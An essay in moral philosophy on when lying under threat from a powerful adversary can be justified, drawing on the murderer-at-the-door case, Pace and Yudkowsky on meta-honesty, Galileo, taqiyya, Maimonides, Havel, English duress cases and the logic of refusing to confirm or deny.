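# Lying under pressure from a powerful adversary, and how to tell a real case from a rationalisation

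## The question and the terms it needs

Moral philosophers have long asked whether a person who holds to a rule against lying may break it when a powerful and hostile party is threatening serious harm. In the usual example, armed men come to a house looking for someone they mean to kill, and they ask the householder whether he is inside. She knows he is in the cellar. Augustine and Aquinas held that she may not lie, and so did Kant, who discussed very nearly this case. Benjamin Constant, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick thought that she may. Most people easily side with her, but it is much harder to say which other people, facing which other powers, may also lie if she may.

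Ben Pace, who helps run the internet forum LessWrong, tried to state the exception in the comments on Messinger and Critch's *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty* (2022), a short post about keeping things private without misleading anyone. A person passes the test if each layer of what others learn about her hides the next layer but does not mislead about it. For example, someone who says "I usually treat my health information as private" passes if she is keeping her gout private, but fails if she is hiding a cocaine dealership. Critch writes that he adopted the model in 2008 and has not told a lie since. Messinger is less sure that it covers everything, and guesses that in some situations "glomarizing" (always refusing to confirm or deny, whether or not there is anything to hide) will not be enough.

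A householder hiding guests from men at her door is a good candidate for a real case. If she tells the men that she keeps her guests' whereabouts private, she passes the Onion Test, but the men will then search the cellar for them.

In his comment, Pace names two conditions under which he thinks dishonesty is a serious question. One is that "an extremely powerful force is attempting to extract a specific lie from me". The other is that an extremely powerful and immoral force is "leaving me no control over what it does except via deception". Otherwise he wants to speak plainly. He sets the bar very high, at a powerful entity threatening "you and everything you care about", and applies it throughout life, including to what one tells the government about past jobs, a prospective partner about past relationships, a boss about how the work is going, and anyone about a criminal record.

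His list also includes conversations about one's own honesty. Another commenter contrasted his view with meta-honesty, the proposal in Yudkowsky's *Meta-Honesty* (2018) to be very honest in general and absolutely honest about the circumstances in which one would lie. Pace at first denied the contrast, saying that Yudkowsky held both kinds of talk to one standard and merely found that threats seldom arise in discussions of honesty. He conceded after a reply pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay forbids such lies outright and he reread it. Pace asks for high honesty everywhere and for consistency when one describes it. Unlike Yudkowsky, he allows the same narrow exception in every domain, so a sufficiently terrible adversary could in principle make him lie even about when he would lie.

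Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty* had earlier listed occasions on which he expected he might say something untrue. If a "pathological institution" required him to say certain things with conviction before he could board a plane, he would probably say them. If a corrupt government had unjustly jailed a friend, he might state outright falsehoods to get the friend out. These cases are fairly similar in kind to the two later conditions, but the stakes are much lower, since a missed flight does not threaten everything one cares about. He also included a case with no adversary, in which he gives a simple but slightly misleading answer because he is too worn out for a better one. He is mostly predicting what he would do, and an accurate prediction that he would lie does not make the lie right.

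### Lying, deceiving, misleading, keeping quiet

Suppose the householder says, "No, he left an hour ago." James Edwin Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), gives the traditional definition: to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, with the intention that the other person believe it true. Whether she has lied therefore depends on what she believes and intends. She has lied even if the men do not believe her. She has also lied if, unknown to her, the fugitive climbed out of a cellar window an hour ago and her statement is true by luck. Mahon illustrates this second case with Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner invents a hiding place for a comrade and the comrade turns out to be there.

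To deceive the men is to intentionally cause them to believe something false. She can do this without speaking, for example by leaving the back gate open and a line of footprints across the field. If they look at the footprints and head for the cellar anyway, she has only tried to deceive them.

She can also deceive with the truth. If she says "I saw him running towards the river this morning" so that the men will think he is still out there, her statement may be true but misleading, which philosophers call a palter. On the traditional definition it is not a lie, because she believes what she says. But the philosopher Sissela Bok defined a lie as any intentionally deceptive message that someone states, which includes the sentence about the river. So two people can both claim never to lie and mean different things.

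The householder who says "I won't tell you" is withholding, because she declines to say something but states nothing false. Mahon denies that there are lies of omission, though silence can amount to a statement where everyone has agreed on what it means. He cites a Californian case from 1987 in which a prospective juror neither spoke nor raised his hand when the panel was questioned. The court took this as a "no" and found him guilty of perjury. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan thought that keeping people ignorant is a way of deceiving them, and counted preventing a true belief as "negative" deception. Mahon thinks that not knowing where the fugitive is differs from being wrong about it. His usage is more convenient for this subject, since on Chisholm and Feehan's the householder was deceiving the pursuers from the moment she hid the man.

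Philosophers have not settled whether a lie requires an intention to deceive. Viebahn (2025), in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, takes it as widely accepted that a liar asserts something she disbelieves, but lists the intention to deceive among the open questions. Suppose a frightened witness swears to a falsehood so that the defendant's friends will not kill him. The evidence against the defendant is overwhelming, and the witness neither expects nor wants anyone in court to believe him. Thomas Carson says that he lies. One could reply that the witness asserts nothing. Krstić (2025), in *On the connection between lying, asserting, and intending to cause beliefs*, sets out the reasoning that asserting something requires intending to give the hearer a reason to believe it, and that liars must assert, so every genuine liar intends to deceive. *Don't be deceived* (2023) defends a different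 answer, that undisguised lies of this sort are both assertions and deceitful. The dispute doesn't affect the householder's case, because she badly wants the men to believe her, but it matters a good deal where a regime makes people recite things that nobody believes.

Alan Donagan went further and made freedom part of the definition, so that nothing a person says under duress counts as a lie. This changes only what we call the householder's answer. She still has to decide what to say to the men, and someone still has to judge whether she should have said it.

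### Right, or only forgivable

Suppose she lies and the fugitive survives. Her friends could say the lie was justified, meaning that she did the right thing in the circumstances. Or they could excuse it, meaning that lying was wrong but nobody can fairly blame a woman who lied at gunpoint.

The choice between calling the lie justified and calling it excusable has practical consequences. If the lie was justified, her neighbours may back up her story, and she could properly have settled on it the night before. Neither follows if it was only excusable, because excusing someone for giving way doesn't mean recommending that anyone give way. So anyone who writes an exception into a rule in advance has to claim that the lies it allows are justified. No one could sensibly adopt the rule "I will not lie, except when I will be acting wrongly but forgivably". Pace makes the stronger claim, that such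 lies can be justified, by referring to situations in which "the moral thing to do is to lie".

The boundary is less clear than this suggests. In *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, Bruno argues that duress, ignorance and compulsion can bear directly on whether an act was permissible, though philosophers usually treat duress as a standard excuse. If he is right, the threat may be part of why the lie was not wrong, as well as a reason to blame the liar less.

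Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, connects justification and excuse differently. On the account he considers, a person has a justification only if there is an undefeated reason for the act and she would still have an excuse if that reason were absent. The householder meets both conditions. The fugitive's life is a reason to lie, and if the men had been harmless but she had reasonably thought otherwise, her honest mistake would have excused her. A second householder might lie to the same men, knowing nothing of any plan to kill, because the fugitive owes him money and he hopes to collect. His lie also saves a life, but without that lucky fact he would have had no excuse, so on this account he has no justification. The same is true of anyone who lies for private reasons and only afterwards finds a noble one.

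Even if a lie would be justified, it remains open whether the householder *may* lie or *must*. Mahon notes that "permissible" covers both the optional and the obligatory. If lying is merely permitted, a scrupulous householder who says "I won't tell you" and takes the consequences has done nothing wrong. If it is a duty, she has failed the man in the cellar, and her having avoided a lie does not justify that to him. Arguments that lying is permitted do not by themselves show that it is a duty. For instance, one can think that an aggressor has no complaint about being lied to and still want a further reason why anyone must lie to him.

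### What the adversary wants

Pace's two conditions appear in one sentence but describe different predicaments. Suppose the men catch the fugitive and then order the householder to sign a paper saying that he attacked them first. She and the men all saw that he did not. This is a demanded lie, one in which the adversary wants a falsehood and usually knows that it is false. If she signs, she gives the men exactly what they want, but they acquire no false belief. If anyone is misled, it is a magistrate, the fugitive's family, or whoever reads the paper later.

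When the men ask where he is, they want the truth so that they can kill him. Her reply is a forced answer, an answer given under threat to a question whose true answer the adversary would misuse. Sometimes an adversary wants cooperation rather than information, such as guidance through the hills, and a promise she does not mean to keep serves the same purpose. In both cases the adversary is the one deceived, and the lie works against its plans.

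The moral arguments therefore differ. A forced answer resembles the defence of another person, which criminal lawyers normally class as a justification. Signing the paper looks more like duress, which they normally class as an excuse, and it harms people who never threatened anybody. A false answer about the cellar also works only if the men believe it, whereas the signed paper may satisfy them even if nobody in the village believes it.

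Pace's conditions also differ in scope, since the one about a demanded lie covers only lies, while the one about lost control covers deception more broadly. If footprints or a true remark about the river would send the men away, she has no need to lie, even though deception is her only influence over them. Someone with a strict rule against lying therefore needs the further claim that nothing short of a lie would work.

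### Power, and who counts as an adversary

Power matters here because it takes away the options of refusing to answer, leaving, or appealing to someone else. A nosy neighbour who asks about the cellar has no right to an answer either, but the householder can refuse him, shut the door, or complain to someone he listens to. The armed men will not accept a refusal or let her leave, and nobody within reach can call them off. If they are the local police, there may be nobody to appeal to at all. A colleague who wants a false entry in the accounts is asking for a specific lie, but the case falls far short of Pace's condition as long as refusing would lead only to an unpleasant afternoon.

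An adversary, in the sense the problem needs, is someone who has power over a person and also intends a serious wrong. Courts, tax offices and large employers can all ruin a person, but they are ordinarily owed the truth, and Pace puts the government first on his list of those to whom one should be honest. "No control over what it does" is not enough as a test, since it describes most people's relation to most governments on most days. The test therefore depends largely on the word "immoral", and people disagree about where it applies. Yudkowsky's example of something a person might need to conceal is having helped a marijuana seller hide from federal agents. Some would call those agents adversaries and others would call them officers enforcing the law, and the person hiding the seller has already taken a side.

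That person also has an interest in the answer. Anyone who invokes the exception decides whether the other party is wicked, whether every honest course has failed and whether the stakes are high enough, and then benefits from the lie. The people lied to cannot dispute these judgements because they do not know about them. An embezzler with the auditors in the next room, for example, faces powerful people who can take his job, his house and his liberty, which is close to everything he cares about. Silence would give him away, and he can influence what they do next only by deceiving them. To fit Pace's description he needs only to believe that the investigation is corrupt, and he has a strong incentive to believe it. He may do so sincerely. He would then have a rationalisation, which is a set of reasons that someone assembles to justify what they already wanted to do and honestly takes for the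 real ones. To him it could feel just like the householder's certainty about the men at her door.

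## When a powerful party demands a particular false statement

If the householder signs the men's false paper, she does not deceive the men. To judge her signature, we need to ask who else will believe it, whether they know about the threat, and who will suffer because of the paper.

Galileo's false statement did fairly little harm to other people. On 22 June 1633 he knelt before the cardinals of the Roman Inquisition and read out a prepared text, in which he abjured, cursed and detested the opinion that the Sun stands still and the Earth moves. He was 69, and his examiners had threatened him with torture the day before. Few historians think he had changed his mind. The Inquisition sent the sentence and the abjuration to its officers across Catholic Europe, who were to inform professors of mathematics. But the sentence mentioned a "rigorous examination", which readers of the time knew implied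 torture or the threat of it. Galileo himself suffered most of the harm, as he remained under house arrest until he died in 1642. Descartes held back a book of his own when he heard the news, but it was the condemnation that alarmed him, and a refusal by Galileo would hardly have made it less alarming.

### Whether a coerced statement is a lie at all

One could defend Galileo by saying that he asserted nothing and therefore told no lie. Tim Kenyon argues in *Assertion and capitulation* (2010) that coercion turns some apparent assertions into mere capitulations. *Coercion and Lies* (Hawley, 2017) reviews Kenyon's dispute with Roy Sorensen over an example from Michael Dummett, in which persecutors force a Christian to say that Jesus Christ is the offspring of the devil. They know he won't believe it and only want him to say it. Kenyon compares such a speaker to an actor on a stage. Listeners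 who know about the threat cannot fairly ask him to defend or retract his words, and they are not entitled to act on them.

Sorensen thinks a person who capitulates can be lying, though forgivably. He asks why victims would struggle so hard against saying such things if they were not assertions, and he points out that much ordinary speech is made under some pressure and still counts as assertion. Kenyon attributes the struggle to pride and dignity. That seems to explain it, since people also hate being made to kneel, and kneeling asserts nothing. Sorensen's point about ordinary pressure is harder to answer. Hawley concedes there is no sharp line between coercion and lesser pressure, and relies on there being plenty of clear cases.

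Hawley's own argument starts from gifts. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger has not given it away, and he may take it back if he gets the chance. Most philosophers likewise hold that a promise to a mugger gives him no right to have it kept. In both cases the threat takes away the victim's power to change who owes what to whom. Hawley argues that asserting uses the same sort of power, because a person who asserts something makes herself answerable for its truth. If a threat removes that power too, a coerced "assertion" is not an assertion and so cannot be a lie.

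Hawley's view that a coerced statement is not an assertion is less convincing when the listener knows nothing about the threat, though Hawley applies it there too. Suppose the magistrate who reads the householder's paper doesn't know that armed men stood over her, and relies on her signature as he would on anyone's. Hawley would say that his ignorance and innocence matter to whether she was justified in signing, but don't make the signature an assertion. The traditional definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only a statement, not an assertion, so on that definition she lies to the magistrate if she means him to believe her. *Don't be deceived* argues that a speaker can try to deceive an institution even when everyone representing it in the room knows the truth. On that view, Galileo could have been trying to deceive the Inquisition as an office, even if he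 had no hope of fooling any of the cardinals.

Whether a forced false statement counts as a lie matters little, though. Hawley imagines a neighbour who threatens to daub graffiti on her front door unless she pays for a hit on the neighbour's ex-husband. If she pays, the money is not a gift, but she has still put her paintwork before a man's life. Likewise, someone who says "it wasn't a lie, they forced me" still has to answer for the effects of his words. Hawley's argument would let a person with a strict rule against lying avoid making an exception for demanded lies, but the rule would then not forbid a threatened witness from committing perjury that gets an innocent person hanged.

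Speakers can sometimes make sure that nobody innocent is fooled. Hawley notes that when North Korea captured the American ship USS *Pueblo* in 1968, the crew improvised signals that they were speaking under duress. Several of them raised their middle fingers in propaganda photographs, and they told the guards that this was a Hawaiian good-luck sign. The guards beat them badly when they found out what it meant. That December, Major General Gilbert Woodward signed a North Korean confession of spying, but first he announced that the document was false and that he was signing only to free the 82 surviving crew members. He seems to have deceived no one except North Koreans who heard about the signature but not the announcement.

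### Renouncing a faith in words

Religious communities had to think about demanded lies early, because persecutors often required only that believers say something against their faith. Under verse 16:106 of the Qur'an, those who abandon their faith face God's wrath, but anyone who acts under compulsion while his heart remains firm in it is exempt. Muslim commentators connect the verse with Ammar ibn Yasir, an early convert whom the Meccans tortured until he praised their gods. Muhammad reportedly asked him how his heart was, and told him to say the same thing if they tortured him again. On this view, God is the hearer who matters most, and the false statement does not deceive him.

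Muslim jurists drew on this verse, among others, to develop *taqiyya*, the concealment or denial of one's faith when disclosing it would be dangerous. Shi'i Muslims worked the doctrine out most fully, since they often lived as a minority under hostile Sunni rulers, but Sunni jurists accept a similar allowance for duress. The jurists do not describe a general licence for Muslims to lie to everyone else, though hostile writers present it as one. Taqiyya does go further than Ammar's case. His torturers had no reason to think they had changed his mind, whereas a Shi'i who tells an official that he is a Sunni wants to be believed, and so gives a forced answer.

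Maimonides faced a purer case of a demand to lie in about 1160. The Almohads, a Muslim movement that had conquered Morocco and much of Spain, required Jews to convert, leave or die. Many Jews had nowhere to go, so they recited the Islamic confession of faith and kept Jewish law in secret (Stitskin, 2019, *Maimonides Letter on Apostasy*). A rabbi living elsewhere ruled that anyone who had publicly said the words was no longer a Jew, whatever he did at home. According to Stitskin, some who heard this were so disheartened that they considered converting in earnest, since their own side had already cast them out.

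Maimonides, then in his mid-twenties, wrote a letter against the ruling. He argued that earlier persecutors had forced Jews to break the commandments through their actions, while these demanded only an empty formula, which the Muslims themselves knew people said insincerely. *Martyrdom or Conversion* (Arslan, 2025) treats this contrast as Maimonides' main emphasis. His answer to anyone who asked whether to die or say the formula was "Utter the formula and live!" He praised those who had chosen death, although Stitskin notes that his later law code takes the opposite view.

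That the Almohads wanted "only words" is a weak argument by itself, because perjury is only words too. It is a stronger argument that the words fooled nobody who mattered and condemned no one. Maimonides was living in Fez under the Almohads, while the severe rabbi was safe somewhere else, so he might have been defending his own conduct. But he attached a demanding condition that a man looking for a comfortable excuse would probably have left out. Anyone who said the formula had to leave as soon as he could, abandoning his home, his possessions and if necessary his children. Maimonides had no patience with people who eased their consciences by citing their houses and families, and even less with those who proposed to wait in Morocco for the Messiah. He left for the eastern Mediterranean himself a few years later.

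### Statements that nobody believes

Maimonides could excuse the formula partly because it convinced no one. Václav Havel, the Czech dissident and later president, thought that a regime could benefit greatly from statements that convinced no one. In his essay *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), a greengrocer puts a sign in his window that reads "Workers of the world, unite!" He doesn't care about the workers, and his customers don't read the sign. Havel says its real meaning is that the greengrocer is afraid and will obey. The greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign that said so plainly, and the slogan spares him that shame. His sign also becomes part of everyone else's surroundings. An office worker who walks past it has put up a similar notice in her own corridor, and each of them makes it a little harder for the other to stop.

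In *Live Not by Lies*, dated 12 February 1974, the day the Soviet police arrested him, Alexander Solzhenitsyn asked readers not to sign, say or vote for anything they thought false, and to walk out of meetings where speakers lied. He didn't ask them to preach the truth in public squares, because he thought they weren't ready. He argued that violence needs lies to cover it, so if enough people stopped helping with the lies, the violence would be exposed and would fail. He admitted that some people who refused to lie would lose their jobs.

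Hawley reports that Jennifer Saul finds it somewhat reasonable to say that such statements stop being lies when everyone must make them and everyone knows they are false. But Saul worries that saying this would hide one of the terrible things a totalitarian state does, which is to force people to lie. Hawley denies that such statements are lies, but leaves it as an empirical question whether even openly insincere statements gradually lend legitimacy to their content.

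Havel would agree that a single sign in a single shop does very little, but the pressure on the office worker consists of many such signs, and a greengrocer who takes his down shows her that it can be done. So I think the harm of displaying it is real but small. The greengrocer's risk is also limited, though unpleasant. He could lose his post as manager, some of his pay, and perhaps his children's chance of higher education. A Jew in Fez who refused the formula risked his life. Havel and Solzhenitsyn make a good case for refusing when the risk is like the greengrocer's, but one can accept that case without expecting people to refuse when they could be killed for it.

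People also believe forced statements more often than one might expect. At the last of the major Moscow show trials, in March 1938, Nikolai Krestinsky, a former deputy commissar for foreign affairs, told the court that he was not guilty and that his earlier confession was false. The next day he confessed again. Many observers concluded that he had been coerced in between. But the American ambassador, Joseph Davies, who attended the trial, reported to Washington that the evidence had proved treason.

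### False evidence under threat in English law

English judges have had to decide when a threat should clear a person who lied in court. In *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971), the Court of Appeal heard the appeals of Linda Hudson, 17, and Elaine Taylor, 19. They had been the main prosecution witnesses against a man called Wright, who was charged with wounding another man in a Salford pub. A group of men, including one named Farrell who had a reputation for violence, warned Hudson that they would cut her up if she told on Wright. Hudson told Taylor about the threat, and Taylor had already had warnings from other girls. When they arrived at the trial, they saw Farrell in the public gallery. Both failed to identify Wright, and the jury acquitted him.

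At their own trial for perjury, they admitted lying and pleaded duress. The judge told the jury that they could not rely on that defence, because nobody could have carried out the threat in a courtroom with police present. The jury convicted them, and they received a conditional discharge. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. It held that the threat had to be influencing them when they lied, but the injury could come later. Farrell's threat was no less compelling if he could carry it out "in the streets of Salford the same night".

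The prosecution also argued that anyone who could have gone to the police and didn't should lose the defence. The court thought this too severe, since it would limit the defence to little more than captives and people the threat caught without warning. It said a jury should instead ask whether the witness had a reasonable chance to make the threat harmless, given her age, her circumstances and the risks of trying. The judges held that the jury should have decided whether Hudson and Taylor acted under duress, and made no finding on that themselves.

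In *R v Hasan* (2005), the House of Lords considerably narrowed the defence of duress. Aytach Hasan, who had worked as a driver and minder for a woman running an escort agency, broke into a house with a knife and tried to empty the safe. He said that her boyfriend, who boasted of three recent murders, had threatened to harm him and his family unless he did it. The trial judge asked the jury whether Hasan genuinely believed in the threat, "rightly or wrongly", but the Lords held that the belief must also be reasonable. The judge had also asked whether Hasan put himself where he knew that threats were likely. According to *R v Hasan* (2005), a case note from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, the Lords denied the defence to anyone who chose to associate with criminals and ought to have foreseen a risk of threats of violence.

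Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech, also said that *Hudson and Taylor* was wrong about timing. He sympathised with the two young women, but thought that a witness in a crown court had some way to avoid a threat that nobody could carry out there and then. A defendant must now expect the harm to follow immediately or almost immediately if she refuses. e-lawresources' *The Defence of Duress in Criminal Law*, a guide for students, lists the other requirements. The threat must be of death or serious injury, to the defendant or to someone for whom she is responsible, and great enough to overcome ordinary powers of resistance. The person making it must also order a particular crime. A man who robs a bank to repay a violent lender does not qualify, because the lender did not tell him to commit robbery.

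These conditions were hard for Jennifer Johnson to meet. The Court of Appeal's *R v Johnson* (2022) recounts that her partner, Russell Bishop, stood trial in 1987 for murdering two nine-year-old girls, and that she swore a sweatshirt linked to the killer was not his. The jury acquitted him. In 1990 he abducted, assaulted and strangled a seven-year-old, who survived and identified him, and in 2018 a second jury convicted him of the murders. When prosecutors charged Johnson, she admitted that she had lied and said that Bishop had threatened to kill her. The psychiatrists on both sides accepted that he had been violent to her.

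The trial judge told the jury to consider whether Johnson could have told the police, court staff or the judge about the threats. They convicted her, and she received six years. Her lawyers objected that the defence of duress fails people in violent and controlling relationships. The Court of Appeal replied that unless the defence required immediate harm and no means of escape, it would become open-ended and perhaps impossible to disprove. That is a serious practical problem, because once duress is raised, the prosecution must disprove it. But a violent partner can be frightening for years without ever being about to strike, so juries applying the rule probably convict some people whose fear was real. Johnson's motives also seem to have been mixed. The sentencing judge concluded that she had lied mainly because she could not face life without Bishop.

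The court in 1971 wrote of threats that overbear the will, as if the two witnesses had not really chosen to lie, but by their own account they were frightened and decided to do it. Hawley distinguishes a threat that paralyses someone from a threat that makes one option dreadful, and the threats against Hudson and Taylor were of the second kind. She adds that a person who tramples a flower bed at gunpoint is normally justified, not merely excused, because trampling it was the right thing to do. Lawyers nevertheless treat duress as an excuse, and Lord Bingham gave a good reason. The victim of a crime committed under duress has usually done nothing to the defendant, unlike an attacker whom someone fights off. The owner of the flower bed is owed little more than an apology and replacement plants. But the man wounded in the Salford pub lost the evidence of both main witnesses, and it would be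 strange to tell him that they had done right.

### Promises made under threat

Some demanded statements are promises. The text Galileo read out in 1633 also committed him to denounce any heretic he met to the Inquisition. On the usual view, a coerced promise like this isn't binding. Seana Shiffrin accepts that the coercer gains no right to performance, but thinks some coerced promises still give the victim a reason to keep them. *Promising Under Duress* (Saprai 2019) explains that Shiffrin distinguishes promises the coercer dictates from those the victim initiates. Galileo's was dictated, so on her account it didn't bind him. Suppose instead that a woman tells her kidnapper, "Untie me, and I'll wait an hour before I call the police." Because she proposed the terms herself, Shiffrin thinks she may be obliged to wait the hour if he unties her.

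Simpson explains Shiffrin's reason in *Speech Matters*, a review of her 2014 book of the same name. People in conflict need a way to make commitments that count, because otherwise they can only use force on each other. By keeping her word, the woman treats the kidnapper as someone who can still return to decent relations with other people, and the two of them may have begun to build a little trust. Shiffrin doesn't want courts to enforce such promises, since the community would then be backing the kidnapper. Hawley mentions a parallel argument by John Deigh that soldiers who surrender may be bound by their promise to stop fighting. An army that expected them to break it would have a reason to stop taking prisoners.

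Simpson objects that Shiffrin treats a broken promise or a trick as if it could rule out reconciliation for good. He argues that if people can rebuild relations with muggers and murderers, as she maintains, they can surely do so with someone who once tricked a mugger. He suggests that the woman has a real reason to keep her word, but that an emergency can override it. Saprai, by contrast, argues, as Hobbes did, that even the coercer has a right to have a coerced promise kept. Eric Chwang, in *On Coerced Promises* (2011), denies that such promises have any moral force.

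Simpson's position seems the most sensible of these. It explains why the woman should normally wait the hour, and why she should call the police at once if she learns that the kidnapper has driven off to take somebody else.

### When someone else pays

If Galileo had kept his promise to denounce heretics, he would have brought other people before the court that had threatened him. The defendants at the Moscow trial of August 1936 did something like this in public. Grigory Zinoviev, Lev Kamenev and fourteen others were tried for a terrorist conspiracy that did not exist, and several of them named other old Bolsheviks as accomplices, including Nikolai Bukharin, Alexei Rykov and Mikhail Tomsky. The prosecutor announced an investigation of these men on 21 August, and Tomsky shot himself the next day. The state shot Bukharin and Rykov in 1938. The testimony harmed these men whether or not anyone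 in the courtroom believed it, because the prosecutor needed only to have it on record.

The defendants and their families were in terrible danger, and few people would want to blame them. But excusing them is different from saying they did right. Galileo could weigh the harm to his own reputation as an astronomer, and a Jew in Fez could weigh the harm to himself of saying the formula, but Zinoviev had no right to decide that Bukharin's life should be given up to save his own. He might have said that Stalin would destroy Bukharin with or without his help. He might have been right, but each of the sixteen could have said the same, and the interrogators worked hard to get their testimony, which suggests that it mattered.

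Traditions that allow people to lie under threat tend not to allow them to cause another person's death. According to a saying that Shi'i collections attribute to the imam Muhammad al-Baqir, *taqiyya* exists to prevent bloodshed, and there is no *taqiyya* where it would lead to bloodshed. The Talmud tells of a man whose governor ordered him to kill someone or die. The sage Rava told him to accept death, and asked what made him think his blood was redder than the other man's. English law does not allow duress as a defence to murder, however severe the threat.

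Perjury can get someone executed, even though English law does not treat it as murder. The statement the householder is asked to sign says that the fugitive attacked the armed men first. If they have already killed him, signing it deprives his family of the truth about how he died. That is a serious wrong, but she can partly repair it by telling them when the men have gone. If he is alive and awaiting trial, signing it may get him hanged before she can tell the truth.

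## When silence gives the truth away and no other means is left

While the armed men are still looking for the fugitive, they want to know whether he is in the householder's house. A strict opponent of lying will tell her to refuse to answer, since a refusal states nothing false. But the men can learn a lot from a refusal, and how much depends mainly on what her neighbours do.

Suppose the district has 10,000 houses and 100 of them hide a fugitive. The men ask at every door whether a fugitive is inside. The households hiding someone won't lie, so they refuse to answer. If all the other households say "no", a refusal proves that there is a fugitive inside.

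Some innocent people will probably refuse too, out of stubbornness or because they dislike the men. If 1% of them do, that adds 99 refusals to the 100 from hiders, and a house that refuses has about a 50% chance of holding a fugitive. If 10% of innocent households refuse, there are 1,090 refusals and the chance falls to about 9%. That is much better for the man in the cellar, but the men still have reason to think the house about nine times as likely to hold a fugitive as they did before the householder spoke. The chance would return to 1% only if every innocent household refused.

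If the hiders say "no" like everyone else, the men hear 10,000 denials, 100 of them false. The chance that someone is hidden in any given house is still 1%, so the men have learned nothing from the answers.

So the lie achieves less than people tend to think. If the men realise that hiders lie, a "no" won't persuade them that the house is empty, but it avoids singling the house out, which is enough if they won't search on a 1% chance. If they saw the fugitive run up her lane and already think it 60% likely that he is inside, her "no" won't change that and they will search. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, points out that if murderers always announced their purpose and everyone lied to them, they would expect the lie and it would not deceive them. But the householder may not need to deceive them, as long as they have no more reason to search her cellar than the one next door. Proops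 and Sorensen, in *De-stigmatizing the Exegetical Attribution of Lies*, report that Kant once taught something close to this, that a false answer to a man who has you by the throat is not a lie, because he knows you will withhold the truth.

### Why the innocent speak up

Innocent households have good reason to answer, since refusing may get their furniture smashed. Businesses face the same pressure. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if sellers can cheaply prove how good their products are, nearly all will. The best sellers disclose first, so that buyers won't lump them in with the rest. The best of those still silent then have the same motive, and so on down, until buyers can safely assume the worst of anyone who says nothing.

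In practice people are less suspicious than this. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people play a game in which a "sender" saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or keep quiet. The sender earned more if the "receiver" guessed high, and the receiver earned more by guessing accurately. In theory everyone with a 2 or better should reveal it. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 did, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet and earned more by doing so, because receivers guessed too high. Receivers stayed too trusting over 45 rounds, except in the version where they learned the true number after every round. A patrol on its first day might therefore take a householder's refusal to answer for rudeness, while one that has searched houses for a month has had plenty of feedback and is more likely to see what the refusal means.

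The senders in this game could not lie, but anyone in the district can say "no", whether or not it is true. The closest a household can come to proving its answer is to say "come in and look", and an innocent household loses little by offering this. If most innocent households do, a hider who says "no" and blocks the doorway gives herself away nearly as much as if she had refused to answer. She may have to invite the men in and hope they don't bother to look.

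Her lie also makes her neighbours' honest denials less believable. When one house in 100 hides a fugitive, a "no" is still true 99 times in 100. If half the houses hid someone and all of them denied it, the men could not rely on a "no" and would search everybody. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, use this effect to defend a suspect's right to silence against Jeremy Bentham's objection that it helps only the guilty, because innocent people are eager to explain themselves. They argue that guilty suspects who cannot safely stay silent will lie, and will tell much the same stories as the innocent. Courts will then distrust any unsupported story and convict innocent people who have only their word to offer. If courts may not hold silence against a suspect, many guilty suspects will prefer it, since the prosecution can use a lie against them once the police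 expose it. Courts can then more easily believe the suspects who do protest their innocence.

The protection given by the right to silence depends on a court that can tell jurors to ignore a suspect's refusal to answer. The householder facing armed men has no such protection. A suspect whose police and courts respect the right can keep a secret honestly, and so has a much weaker case for lying than the householder.

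### Refusing every time

The householder could try to make her refusals uninformative by Glomarizing, which means refusing to answer even when the cellar is empty. The word comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When journalists asked for records about it, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

American officials treat questions about nuclear weapons in the same way. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear-Radiological Incident Public Affairs (PA) Guidance* (2015), they must neither confirm nor deny that there are nuclear weapons at any location, even when everyone thinks the answer is obvious. If officials said "no" about the bases that obviously had none, people would take a refusal about any other base as a "yes". Britain's information regulator, the ICO, warns public bodies in *Can we use this exemption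 to neither confirm nor deny?* that if they refuse only when they hold the information, people will notice over time.

In an accident, American policy allows officials to confirm a weapon's presence in order to protect the public or prevent panic. Officials also say that the United States does not generally put nuclear weapons on surface ships or attack submarines, so refusing to confirm or deny conceals less. Larsen and Wirtz (2025), in *Neither Confirm nor Deny*, think that the return of a nuclear cruise missile launched from submarines challenges such statements. The Navy would have to choose carefully when to stop making them, because stopping in the month the missiles went aboard would reveal that they were there.

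Yudkowsky accepts Glomarization for submarines and for an author who wants to stay anonymous, but in *Meta-Honesty* he argues that it cannot work for hiding fugitives. Suppose he hid someone last night and a friend asks what he was doing. If he says "I can't confirm or deny" only about such nights, his friend can infer that he was hiding someone. To be consistent, he would have to say it about every evening of his life, because he might have been hiding someone on any of them. He would also have to say it about every other subject on which he might one day have a secret, so he could never answer anything.

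His other reason is that the federal agents at his door have not spent years listening to him refuse, so they see only a man who won't say where he was. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the men judge a refusal by how often innocent households refuse. One woman's habits hardly change that figure, unless the men know about them.

An enemy also can't board a submarine to check. A whole village could agree to refuse to answer, and the men would then learn nothing from a refusal, but they could still search every house.

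Yudkowsky concludes that an honest person may deny the truth in this case. If he tells a friend who knows his rules that he stayed at home, she can rule out the cinema, because he wouldn't lie about that, and a secret date, because he would have said he couldn't tell her. She can't rule out a fugitive, so for her his denial works like the "no" that leaves the chance at 1%. He admits that the denial is still deception, since even a friend who has discussed the rules with him won't have them in mind every time he speaks.

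### What has to fail first

A lie is a last resort when refusal, silence, resistance and escape have failed or would plainly fail. The words "would plainly fail" are necessary because the householder can't try the alternatives one after another. If she begins with "I won't tell you" and the men start for the cellar, it is too late to say that the person she is hiding isn't there. She has to judge beforehand, perhaps in a few seconds, which honest options are hopeless.

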